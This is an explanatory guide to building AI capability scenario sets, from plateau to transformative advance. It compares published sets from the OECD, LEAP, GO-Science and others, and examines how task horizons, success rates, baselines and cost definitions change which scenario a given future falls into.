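# How to define a set of AI capability scenarios, from plateau to transformative advance

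## What a capability scenario set is, and which sets exist

A capability scenario describes what the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do by a stated date, leaving aside how widely people use them. A scenario set is the full list of scenarios that a forecaster chooses among or divides probability across. A typical set has four scenarios. In a plateau, the best systems at the end of the forecast period can do roughly what they could do at its start. In an incremental advance, capability keeps rising but clearly more slowly than on the recent trend. In a substantial advance, it keeps rising at about the recent trend. In a transformative advance, AI matches or exceeds humans across most or all kinds of task.

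Since 2025, governments, international bodies and research institutes have published several scenario sets covering the years to about 2030. Some are meant to help officials rehearse decisions against a range of futures. Others are meant for experts to assign probabilities to those futures, which requires much more precise wording.

### Scenarios, point forecasts and stories

A point forecast gives a single value for a single quantity. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, their median forecast was that training and running AI systems would take 7.4% of US electricity consumption by the end of 2030. Anyone with the electricity statistics will then be able to check the forecast.

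A scenario covers many quantities but specifies each only loosely. For example, many different worlds would fit the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) scenario called "Progress Slows". *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes it roughly as a world in which AI systems in 2030 act as useful assistants, finish well-scoped tasks that would take a person hours or days, and still rely on people to review important decisions.

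A story describes only one of those worlds. In *The future of AI*, a set of narratives from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), an invented company named FrontierAI starts 2027 with a training run five times larger than any public model's. The result disappoints, the chief executive mentions a possible "AI winter" in an interview, and AI shares collapse. Each added event makes the story easier to picture but less probable, because all the events have to happen. Suppose a plateau has a probability of 10%, and a share crash would follow a plateau half the time. A story with both has a probability of 5%, and including the interview lowers it further.

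CFG gives each of its scenarios two endings. In the second ending of "Plateau", FrontierAI's gamble succeeds and produces a system that works reliably over longer stretches. That story is good for testing a cybersecurity policy, but a forecaster who had put 10% on "Plateau" would not know whether it had come true.

### Mutually exclusive and exhaustive

A set is mutually exclusive when no future fits two of its scenarios, and exhaustive when every possible future fits at least one. For example, a set could have three scenarios for the longest software task that AI can complete at the end of 2030: under a day, at least a day but under a month, and a month or more. Every possible result fits exactly one of these. Without the middle scenario, the set would not be exhaustive, because a result of one week would fit neither of the others. If the scenarios were instead "at least a day" and "at least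 a week", they would not be mutually exclusive, because a result of two weeks would fit both.

The probabilities of scenarios can be added together only if the scenarios exclude one another. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, the appliedAI Institute's outlook for European decision-makers, gives 5% to "Plateau", 50% to "Continued Pace" and 45% to "Accelerated Pace", and states that the three are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. It labels some policy measures, such as preparing for AI-powered cyberattacks, "Conditional (95%)", which is the sum of the probabilities of the two faster projections. If those two overlapped, the sum would count the shared futures twice, and if the three projections left some futures out, there would be no reason for their probabilities to total 100%.

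### Capability and adoption

The capabilities of the best AI systems and their adoption often advance at different speeds. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Diagnostic systems that match human doctors in research settings often need three to five further years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training. A scenario that fixes capability and adoption together ("AI exceeds most professionals and most firms have reorganised around it") excludes a world where AI systems are very capable but hospitals are slow to adopt them.

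The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) deliberately combines AI capability with workforce readiness. It crosses two speeds of AI advancement, exponential and incremental, with two states of the workforce, widely ready for AI or not, which gives four scenarios but only two levels of capability. "Supercharged Progress" and "The Age of Displacement" both assume exponential advancement and differ in how well workers cope. In "Stalled Progress", AI advances steadily but workers lack the skills to use it, so the scenario has little in common with the OECD's "Progress Stalls" despite the similar name. This design suits a study of jobs but would mislead if used as a measure of AI progress.

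Scenario sets that focus on capability therefore keep adoption out of their definitions. The appliedAI Institute treats adoption and policy as consequences of its projections. In Hobbs and colleagues' scenario where progress stops, existing capabilities keep spreading through the economy. Slow adoption can still hold capability back, because companies that earn too little from their systems may cut spending on training the next ones. Bengio and colleagues list this as one way progress could slow. A forecaster can cite weak adoption as a reason to expect a plateau without making it part of the definition.

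### Dates and measures

The baseline date is the date whose AI systems count as "today" when someone judges progress. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, used information available up to October 2025. The choice of date makes a large difference. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report by the UK's Government Office for Science, cites figures from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. For software tasks, at a success rate of around 50%, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. "No progress since the baseline" would therefore mean tasks of about 4 minutes with a March 2024 baseline, but 12 hours with a February 2026 one.

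The target date is the date at which someone judges the scenario. The OECD's descriptions refer to mid-2030, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the end of 2030. Bengio and colleagues give a long-run trend in which the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, so it would nearly double between those two dates. The rise that GO-Science cites works out at a doubling roughly every three months, which would nearly quadruple the length over the same period, though two endpoints are weak evidence of a trend. Either rate is enough to move a borderline case from one scenario to the next.

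A benchmark is a fixed collection of test tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of doctoral-level science questions. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI systems scored only slightly better than chance on a benchmark of this kind in 2023 and outperformed human experts by 2025.

The task horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Bengio and colleagues found that the best systems they reviewed had horizons of just over two hours at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. A scenario that mentions "two-hour tasks" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives a success rate.

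### Scenarios for planning and scenarios for forecasting

Most published sets follow an exploratory tradition and are meant for planning. GO-Science describes scenarios as structured, evidence-informed narratives for situations in which people cannot calculate the odds and may not know the range of outcomes. An official takes a draft policy, asks how it would fare in each future, and revises it where it does badly. Scenarios for this use must be coherent and challenging, but they need not be likely, and the official does not need to know their probabilities.

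Probabilities would not fit GO-Science's earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), anyway, because of how it was built. In 2023 GO-Science staff chose five critical uncertainties, factors that were both highly important and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. They set two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They then removed the inconsistent combinations, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Nobody selected for likelihood. GO-Science also left out any largely benign future and assumed no new policy from the UK government, while conceding that a government which does nothing until 2030 is implausible. Taken literally, none of the five scenarios can be expected to happen. The 2026 set follows the same method with six uncertainties, and GO-Science says its scenarios are not mutually exclusive.

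The OECD's set is also exploratory, but it focuses much more narrowly on capability and grades each scenario on nine indicators of AI ability. In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the uncertainty too great, so the four scenarios should not be read as having a 25% chance each. They add that the scenarios do not cover every plausible future. Hobbs and colleagues also asked experts what they expected by 2030. The answers matched the two middle scenarios, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", although all the experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

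In the forecasting tradition, scenarios serve as answer options, so together they must cover every possible future without overlapping. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), written for the Forecasting Research Institute, presents the main example, a repeated survey known as LEAP. It offers scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and panelists choose the one closest to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes LEAP's finding that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" for 2030 and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". Critics dispute whether the slow scenario is slow enough to be called that. This matters more for forecasting than for planning because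 it affects what the 28% means.

The appliedAI Institute's set combines elements of both traditions. The institute assigns probabilities to its three projections and claims that together they cover all possibilities, but their main use is to sort policy measures by urgency.

The main sets compare as follows. Few have a baseline dated to the month. For the others, the baseline used here is the year the set was written or the year its narrative begins.

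| Set | Published | Scenarios | Baseline date | Target date | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, by Hobbs and colleagues | February 2026 | 4 | October 2025 | Mid-2030 | No |
| LEAP, by Murphy and colleagues | 2025 | 3 | 2025 | End of 2030 | Yes, as expected shares of the panel |
| appliedAI Institute | 2026 (updated August) | 3 | 2026 | 2029 | Yes: 5%, 50%, 45% |
| UK government, by GO-Science | 2025 (built in 2023) | 5 | 2023 | 2030 | No |
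| UK government, by GO-Science | June 2026 | 5, in 3 capability trajectories | 2026 | 2030 | No |
| CFG | 2025 | 5, with 10 endings | Mid-2025 | About 2029 | No |
| World Economic Forum | January 2026 | 4 | 2025 | 2030 | No |

### The plausible range to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, offers the closest thing to an agreed range of scenarios. According to the report, progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy could cause a slowdown or plateau, while progress could accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself. The report uses the OECD's four scenarios to illustrate this range and finds little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely.

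"Plausible" here means only that the evidence does not rule a future out. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance of one route to the top of the range, in which AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with strong prediction records, gave 8%.

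A plateau looks less likely than it did at the OECD's evidence cutoff in October 2025. GO-Science concluded in June 2026 that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and the lowest of its three trajectories is a slowdown rather than a plateau. The appliedAI Institute also considers a plateau unlikely, at 5%, though this is its own assessment and covers a period ending in 2029. A set meant for forecasting still needs to include a plateau so that forecasters can assign a probability to it, even one as low as 5%.

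The four levels introduced at the start correspond to the OECD's scenarios approximately:

- Plateau: "Progress Stalls"
- Incremental advance: "Progress Slows"
- Substantial advance: "Progress Continues"
- Transformative advance: "Progress Accelerates"

The OECD's scenarios match the range from plateau to transformative advance least closely at the top. Some authors call AI transformative because of its effect on society, whereas the OECD's top scenario, "Progress Accelerates", describes AI's abilities. The scenario also combines a rate of progress with a level of ability. In it, progress is faster than it was from 2020 to 2025, and AI equals or surpasses humans on most or all cognitive abilities by 2030. Progress could well speed up without AI reaching that level by 2030, and such a future would fit the scenario's name but not its description.

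## Choosing what the levels measure

The usual names for the levels describe different things. "Plateau" and "incremental" describe how fast AI improves, whereas "transformative" often describes its effect on society. If the scenarios aren't all defined by one quantity, a single future can fit two of them. Suppose AI systems stop improving soon after the baseline date, but by 2030 companies have used them to automate a large part of office work. This future is a plateau in speed but transformative in effect, so a forecaster who expects it would not know which scenario to assign the probability to.

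Whoever writes the set therefore has to choose one quantity and define every level in terms of it. The four main candidates are how capable AI is at the target date, how fast it is progressing, how autonomously it can work, and how much it affects the economy or society.

### Level, speed, autonomy and effect

The level reached at the target date is the easiest of the four to judge afterwards, because someone in 2030 only has to examine the systems of 2030. But a level leaves out momentum. Two worlds can have equally capable AI at the end of 2030 even though progress stopped three years earlier in one and is accelerating in the other, and they would look very different by 2032. A level also needs a yardstick, usually human performance, which varies from person to person. The 2026 scenarios from GO-Science raise both the yardstick and the share of tasks between the middle and top trajectories.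 AI matches "most humans" at most cognitive tasks on the middle trajectory, and outperforms "expert humans" at virtually all of them on the top one.

Speed fits the everyday names and answers the common question of whether progress is slowing down. But speed depends on the period over which it is measured. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then reach a plateau. In an invented example, a task horizon starts at 2 hours, doubles every six months for two years to reach 32 hours, and then stays there for three years. A horizon that doubles every 15 months also goes from 2 hours to 32 hours in five years. The average speed is the same in both cases, but in the first, progress stopped three years before the target date. Anyone who defines the levels by speed therefore has to specify whether they mean the average over the whole period or the pace at the end.

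A set of scenarios also has to specify what is speeding up or slowing down. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to count, but it is an input to AI rather than an ability. The Centre for Future Generations projects the size of each year's largest training run in its scenarios, with initial growth of 2.5 times a year in "The Plateau" and 3.5 times in its fastest scenario. It notes that growth in compute and growth in capability are not directly correlated. Someone who tracked only compute would see rapid growth even in a world where AI systems had hardly improved.

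Autonomy is easy to picture because it describes what people still have to do. In the OECD scenarios of Hobbs and colleagues, if progress stalls, people write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the results. If it slows, they hand over clearly scoped tasks and review important decisions. If it continues, they set high-level directions and limits. If it accelerates, AI systems pursue broad strategic goals and revise them as circumstances change.

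An AI system's autonomy depends on permission as well as ability. In "Slow Burn", one of GO-Science's scenarios, organisations often give AI limited access and autonomy for legal, social and safety reasons, so measuring how much AI did unsupervised would underestimate what it could do. The difficulty of the task also matters, since even a thermostat runs for years without supervision. A usable definition has to refer to the autonomy a system could sustain on tasks of a stated difficulty.

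Most governments ultimately care about AI's effects on the economy and society, but these are the hardest to tie to AI's abilities because they also depend on adoption, regulation and investment. LEAP, the survey of experts by Murphy and colleagues, measures these effects separately with the Technological Richter Scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. LEAP uses levels 5 (a commercially successful invention, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers) to 10 (an event on the scale of the rise of humans). Experts gave AI a 32% chance of reaching at least level 9, "technology of the millennium", by the end of 2040. Murphy and colleagues do not plan to judge afterwards which level AI reached, because they consider the question inherently subjective.

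For forecasting, the level reached at the target date is the best of the four choices because judging it takes the fewest further assumptions. The levels can still have names that refer to speed, provided that every forecaster goes by the descriptions. The OECD set, for example, uses such names, but its descriptions mostly concern what AI can do in 2030 and how much help it needs. If one forecaster went by the name and another by the description, they would be giving probabilities for different things.

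### A profile of nine abilities

If the levels measure AI's ability, the scenario writer also has to decide how to express it. The OECD uses its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. Each has five levels, and level 5 means roughly human-level performance. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed and reviewed the scales. The OECD published them in mid-2025 as a beta version, with scores for the most advanced systems of late 2024.

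| Indicator | What it covers | Score, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing language, in speech and in writing | 3 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them appropriately | 2 |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps, for example to predict or explain | 2 |
| Creativity | Producing valuable, novel and surprising work on purpose | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one does not know | 2 |
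| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving knowledge | 3 |
| Vision | Interpreting scenes under varied conditions | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | Handling objects, including planning and adjusting movements | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting autonomously in a natural environment | 2 |

Each indicator combines several dimensions. For vision, these are the variety of objects, the variety of backgrounds, learning, and the diversity of tasks. Robotic intelligence has six, including uncertainty, interaction with humans, and ethics.

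The main advantage of a profile is that it shows uneven progress. If AI became as good as humans at language but robots stayed where they were, the scores would be 5 for language and 2 for robotics, and a reader could see which kinds of work were likely to change. A profile also makes it easier to find where forecasters disagree. Two forecasters who both expect "substantial advance" may find that one is thinking of better reasoning and the other of better robots.

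Each score still obscures some unevenness. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of knowledge, learning and memory, where the leading systems excelled at processing and retrieving large volumes of data but could hardly learn continuously after training. The single score of 3 covers both abilities. With only five levels, AI can also improve a good deal without moving up one.

The nine scores are hard to combine into one scenario. Averaging them, which gives about 2.4 for late 2024, treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and a step in vision as equal to a step in creativity, but the scales don't guarantee either. An average also hides the unevenness that the profile was meant to show. It rises by the same amount whether language improves by two levels or physical manipulation and robotic intelligence improve by one level each.

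The scores also go out of date, because they change only when experts reassess the systems. The OECD set has a baseline date of October 2025, but its starting scores are from late 2024. A gain that AI made between those dates would therefore count as progress after the baseline. If a forecasting set uses the indicators, experts should reassess the systems at the baseline date, and preferably the same experts should score them at the target date.

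### One number or many sketches

A task horizon avoids most of these problems. It is a single number, so it makes two systems easy to rank, and researchers can update it whenever a new model appears. A writer can also set the boundary between levels at any value, such as 8 hours or 5 days.

The number is simple, but it describes only one kind of task. Hobbs and colleagues list horizons at a 50% success rate for seven kinds of task, using METR data from 2025. The horizon was 741 minutes for doctoral-level science questions, 137 minutes for software engineering and 1.8 minutes for operating a computer through its screen. The longest was about 400 times the shortest. The horizons also grew at different rates, doubling every 2.5 months for the science questions but only every 20 months for autonomous driving. People who cite a system's task horizon usually mean its horizon for software tasks,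 because those tasks have the best data. GO-Science warns that such figures come from structured tasks with checkable answers and do not directly measure messier kinds of cognitive work.

A task horizon also becomes less useful at the top of the range. Hobbs and colleagues do not extrapolate beyond tasks of about one month because they assume the measure then stops being a good indicator of capability. A task horizon can help separate an incremental advance from a substantial one, but it cannot establish that AI equals humans at negotiation or scientific judgement.

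LEAP instead describes each scenario in prose. Its sketches of slow, moderate and rapid progress cover research, software, creative work, everyday and business assistance, and robots, so a forecaster can compare the levels field by field. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person 8 hours. In the moderate scenario it can handle almost all jobs of up to 5 days, and in the rapid scenario no human freelancer can outperform it. Robots in the slow scenario can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the moderate scenario they can do this in any US home as fast and reliably as most people. In the rapid scenario they can do it in homes anywhere in the world and can also fix the plumbing.

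Sketches like these suit forecasters who are not specialists in AI measurement, because they can picture a software job or a dishwasher more easily than level 3 in metacognition. They also cover abilities for which no good benchmark exists. However, each sketch combines a dozen or more claims that are unlikely to all be true at once. AI might complete 5-day software jobs, as in the moderate scenario, while robots still need help with the dishwasher. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this, but let each panelist decide how much weight to give robots relative to software.

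A set of scenarios can combine the three forms by defining its levels in prose, attaching a task horizon to the part about software, and using a profile to record how uneven the result was. If two measures can disagree, the set needs to specify which one determines the level.

### What "achieved" has to specify

A statement such as "AI can complete an 8-hour software job" is incomplete unless it also specifies reliability and cost. A system might succeed only once in ten attempts, or only at a cost of thousands of dollars. Under LEAP's rule, a capability counts as achieved if an AI system exists that can perform the task inexpensively and reliably.

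"Inexpensively" means that the computing costs no more than an appropriate human professional would earn in 2025 for spending the same amount of time attempting the task. For example, if a software engineer earns $60 an hour, an AI system that works on a job for 8 hours may use up to $480 of computing. A system that used $2,000 of computing in the same 8 hours would not count, however good the result.

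The phrase "the same amount of time" is ambiguous when AI is faster than people. Suppose the system finishes the engineer's 8-hour job in one hour and uses $100 of computing. That is too expensive compared with one hour of the engineer's pay, but cheap compared with the pay for the whole job. The second comparison fits the purpose of the rule better, since an employer cares about the cost of the finished work. A new set of levels could make this clear by comparing the system's cost with the pay for the time the professional would need to complete the task.

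"Reliably" typically means at least as reliably as the people who did the same task professionally in 2025. This standard varies by field, so a draft of a short story can fail more often than a bookkeeping entry. The standard is fixed at 2025 because professionals who work with AI may become faster and more accurate, and a standard that rose with them would make AI appear not to have improved.

LEAP's wording leaves open whether a system has to be public. Read literally, "there exists an AI system" includes a model that a company uses only internally. The Centre for Future Generations' projections of training compute explicitly include models that developers never release. If ability levels also count internal models, outsiders may not be able to test whether a level has been reached.

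Task horizons handle reliability differently, by fixing a success rate, and the choice of rate can decide which level a system belongs to. According to Hobbs and colleagues, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon on software tasks of 217 minutes at a 50% success rate but 26 minutes at 80%. The 12 hours that GO-Science cites for February 2026 is also a 50% figure. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons was the same as for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about 1.4 hours.

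A hypothetical set could have three levels: tasks of under an hour, tasks of at least an hour but less than an 8-hour working day, and tasks of a working day or more.

| System | Horizon at 50% | Level at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Level at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 217 minutes | An hour to a day | 26 minutes | Under an hour |
| Frontier system, February 2026 | 12 hours | A day or more | About 1.4 hours (estimate) | An hour to a day |

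Both systems drop by one level when the required success rate rises to 80%. Hobbs and colleagues report that, over the long run, horizons at both success rates have doubled every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach an 80% horizon of 217 minutes about 21 months after GPT-5. If both horizons instead rose as fast as GO-Science's figures for 2024 to 2026 imply, it would take about nine months. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the future of AI and still choose different scenarios because one assumed a 50% success rate and the other assumed 80%.

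A 50% success rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a system always succeeds at half the tasks or that it succeeds at every task half the time. The first system is very useful to someone who knows which half it can do, while the second needs checking every time. LEAP's slow scenario, in which a system can do half of all 8-hour freelance jobs, is a stricter test than an 8-hour horizon at 50%, because LEAP also applies a reliability condition to each job that counts.

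### Sets that mix several quantities

Many published sets measure capability alongside other things. GO-Science builds its 2026 scenarios from six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. In the earlier set, labour displacement was part of adoption. GO-Science separated them to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs.

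These scores look like the OECD's but can't be compared with them directly, because the ends of each axis are the extremes that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, not fixed standards. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and a score of 5 means that AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, which is beyond the OECD's human-level 5.

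Two of GO-Science's scenarios show what the extra axes add. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 on capability, and their descriptions of what AI can do are almost identical. They differ in who has access to it and how safe it is. In "Open Frontier", open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with closed ones, and malicious use is widespread. It scores 5 on access, compared with 3 for "Slow Burn", and 2 on security, compared with 4. An official drafting a cybersecurity policy needs this contrast because the same policy could work well in one scenario and fail in the other, even though AI is equally capable in both.

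CFG's scenarios also combine capability with control over it. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place the five scenarios on a chart with the speed of AI progress on one axis and the concentration of development on the other. They state that the dimensions are not precisely defined and the positions are approximate. The scenarios also include assumptions beyond these two dimensions. "The Plateau" assumes that capability hits a ceiling, AI agents struggle with long tasks, adoption grows slowly and private funding for huge training facilities runs out. A world where capability hit the same ceiling but investors kept paying for these facilities would fit the name but contradict the funding assumption.

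The Centre for Future Generations based its scenario narratives on nine yes-or-no parameters, which it narrowed down from 25 factors. Two of these concern what AI can do: whether AI agents can reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps, and whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. The others include safeguards against misuse, the US lead over China and an international safety agreement. The Centre left out job losses and rapid uptake because they follow largely from other factors, such as how autonomous AI systems are.

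Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations, too many to write up. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, explaining that it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. This is a sensible way to keep the set short for planning, but a forecast would still need to give the omitted futures a probability.

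The same problem arises whenever a few scenarios represent many combinations. Suppose a forecaster gives slow progress a 30% probability, split equally among three kinds of world: one like "Slow Burn", one like "Open Frontier", and one where progress is slow but a few companies monopolise the best systems. GO-Science's set has scenarios for only the first two, so someone who added up the probabilities of its slow-progress scenarios would get 20% instead of 30%.

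Mixed sets also build in assumptions about how the quantities change together. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it accepts that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep adoption low. This assumption makes a planning exercise coherent, but a forecasting set should allow experts to disagree with it.

A scenario set can define its levels by capability alone and cover the other quantities in separate questions, each conditional on a given level. For example, if progress is slow, how likely are open-weight models to match closed ones by 2030? The forecaster above could then give slow progress the full 30% and answer the question about open models separately.

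## Setting the lowest level: what counts as a plateau

A forecaster who expects AI to "plateau" could mean that it will stop improving, improve only in small ways, or go on improving slowly. Anyone defining a set of scenarios has to choose one of these meanings for the lowest level, often called the floor, because the three outcomes can have very different probabilities.

The strictest definition of a plateau is no change at all. Almost no future would meet it, because even if every new research idea failed, companies would keep fixing faults and connecting their existing systems to other software. A complete lack of change would also be hard to verify. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the task horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Even twice that estimate falls within the interval, so a judge could easily mistake a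 real improvement for noise, or noise for an improvement.

A lowest level that allows minor improvement avoids both problems, as long as the amount allowed is larger than the measurement error. But someone has to decide how much improvement counts as minor, and any number they choose will look arbitrary.

The broadest definition of the lowest level is slow progress, including none at all. This is easy to describe and few people would call it impossible, but it combines two futures that matter differently to a government. Rules written for today's systems will still fit in 2030 if AI stands still, but may not if it improves slowly. A forecaster who gives a standstill 5% and slow progress 20% can report only the combined 25%, so readers cannot tell how likely the forecaster thinks a standstill is.

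### The OECD's "Progress Stalls"

In the OECD's lowest scenario, a plateau described by Hobbs and colleagues, progress levels off soon after 2025. The best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble the best of 2025, except that developers have made them easier to use and built them into more applications. The 2030 systems process text, speech, images and video, and can do some university-level mathematics. They still make things up, lose track during long tasks and struggle with unfamiliar problems. Their memory is limited to keeping notes and considering a lot of text at once. They can analyse a social situation described in writing but cannot smoothly join a conversation among several people. Robots handle simple tasks in tightly controlled settings, or harder ones after extensive training for a particular setting.

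Hobbs and colleagues describe several ways AI progress could plateau. Larger models and more training in reasoning might stop producing better results, or developers might run out of computing power or data, with no new invention to restore progress as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models did in the past. Investment could also collapse, the public could turn against AI, or governments could stall development, deliberately or by accident. Technical limits alone could cause a plateau, even if investment stays high and the public remains enthusiastic.

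They point to passenger aircraft as a historical parallel. Airliner speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound, which made faster aircraft impractical for passengers. The parallel also shows why a plateau needs a stated measure, since airliners kept getting safer and more fuel-efficient after their speed stopped rising.

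Hobbs and colleagues' evidence for this scenario includes signs that larger models were already bringing smaller gains than developers had expected. They also report that the computing power used for reasoning training had been growing tenfold a year and probably could not keep growing that fast beyond 2026. Against the scenario, they note that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They think some further innovation is likely by 2030, and that larger models would probably bring some improvement even if the gains were disappointing. Both objections count much more against a complete standstill than against a plateau that allows for some improvement.

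The allowance includes the extra user-friendliness and a pair of variants. In each variant, one of the OECD's nine ability scores rises by one level while the others stay at their late-2024 values. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", AI gets better at solving problems in fields such as coding and mathematics, but the gains do not carry over to other work. In "Simple AI Agents", it gets better at checking its own progress and can carry out simple computer tasks for a user.

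The third form is a number. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the task horizon at a 50% success rate stops growing at double its 2025 value. They apply this to seven kinds of task and round the results down. A "day" here means 24 hours, not a working day.

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 (minutes) | Double that (minutes) | Ceiling in the scenario | Recent doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
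| Doctoral-level science questions | 741 | 1,482 | 1 day | 2.5 |
| Mathematics problems | 119 | 238 | 3 hours | 2.9 |
| Software engineering | 137 | 274 | 4 hours | 7 |
| Autonomous driving | 93 | 186 | 3 hours | 20 |
| Using a computer | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3 minutes | 4 |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 | 5 | 4 minutes | 5 |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3 minutes | 6 |

"Progress Stalls" allows only one doubling in software between October 2025 and mid-2030. At the trend of one doubling every seven months, those roughly 56 months would bring eight. But one doubling means a different amount of progress in each row. It equals less than three months of recent progress on science questions but 20 months on driving.

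Even on software tasks alone, some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule of "no more than double" allows little real improvement to a system with a horizon of 10 minutes and considerably more to one with a horizon of 2 hours.

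### How the four-hour ceiling went out of date

In October 2025, METR's highest time-horizon estimate for software tasks was about 2 hours 17 minutes (the 137 minutes in the table), for OpenAI's GPT-5. Hobbs and colleagues also give 217 minutes for GPT-5 in one passage, probably a misreading of "2 hours 17 minutes". They note that the 2025 horizon would double in six months if the trend continued.

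AI passed the four-hour ceiling even sooner. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and in January 2026 METR estimated its time horizon at 320 minutes, or about 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, the same month the OECD published its scenarios. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts that model's time horizon at about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its estimates, at 16 hours or more.

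In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, according to its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A full 20% reduction would bring Claude Opus 4.5 down to 256 minutes, which is still above the rounded ceiling of 240 minutes but below the exact ceiling of 274. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

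A change in the tests makes the date of the crossing less certain. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% although the model was the same. If the ceiling is double GPT-5's horizon, it has to rise as well:

| METR's task collection | GPT-5 | Double GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 138 minutes | 276 minutes | 289 minutes |
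| Enlarged, 228 tasks | 214 minutes | 428 minutes | 320 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 narrowly passed the ceiling on the original tasks but not on the enlarged collection, where Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to clearly pass it, at 12 hours (720 minutes). On either set of tasks, AI passed a ceiling meant to hold until 2030 within about four months of the baseline date.

This doesn't refute "Progress Stalls", because Hobbs and colleagues define the scenario by its description and ability scores, and call exact projections such as the four hours illustrative. But the description has a similar problem, because it requires the best systems of mid-2030 to resemble those of 2025, which struggled to stay coherent on long tasks. If AI stopped improving at the end of 2026, most people would call that a plateau, yet the result would probably fit "Progress Slows" better.

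Newer evidence also points away from a stall that began in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR also investigated Anthropic that month and found, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This acceleration began at almost exactly the OECD's baseline date, though the finding covers only one company and relies on Anthropic's own version of a capability index.

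The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate progress. He reports that the time horizon at an 80% success rate on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. If he is right, progress on practical work may be slower than it looks, but the horizon still grew.

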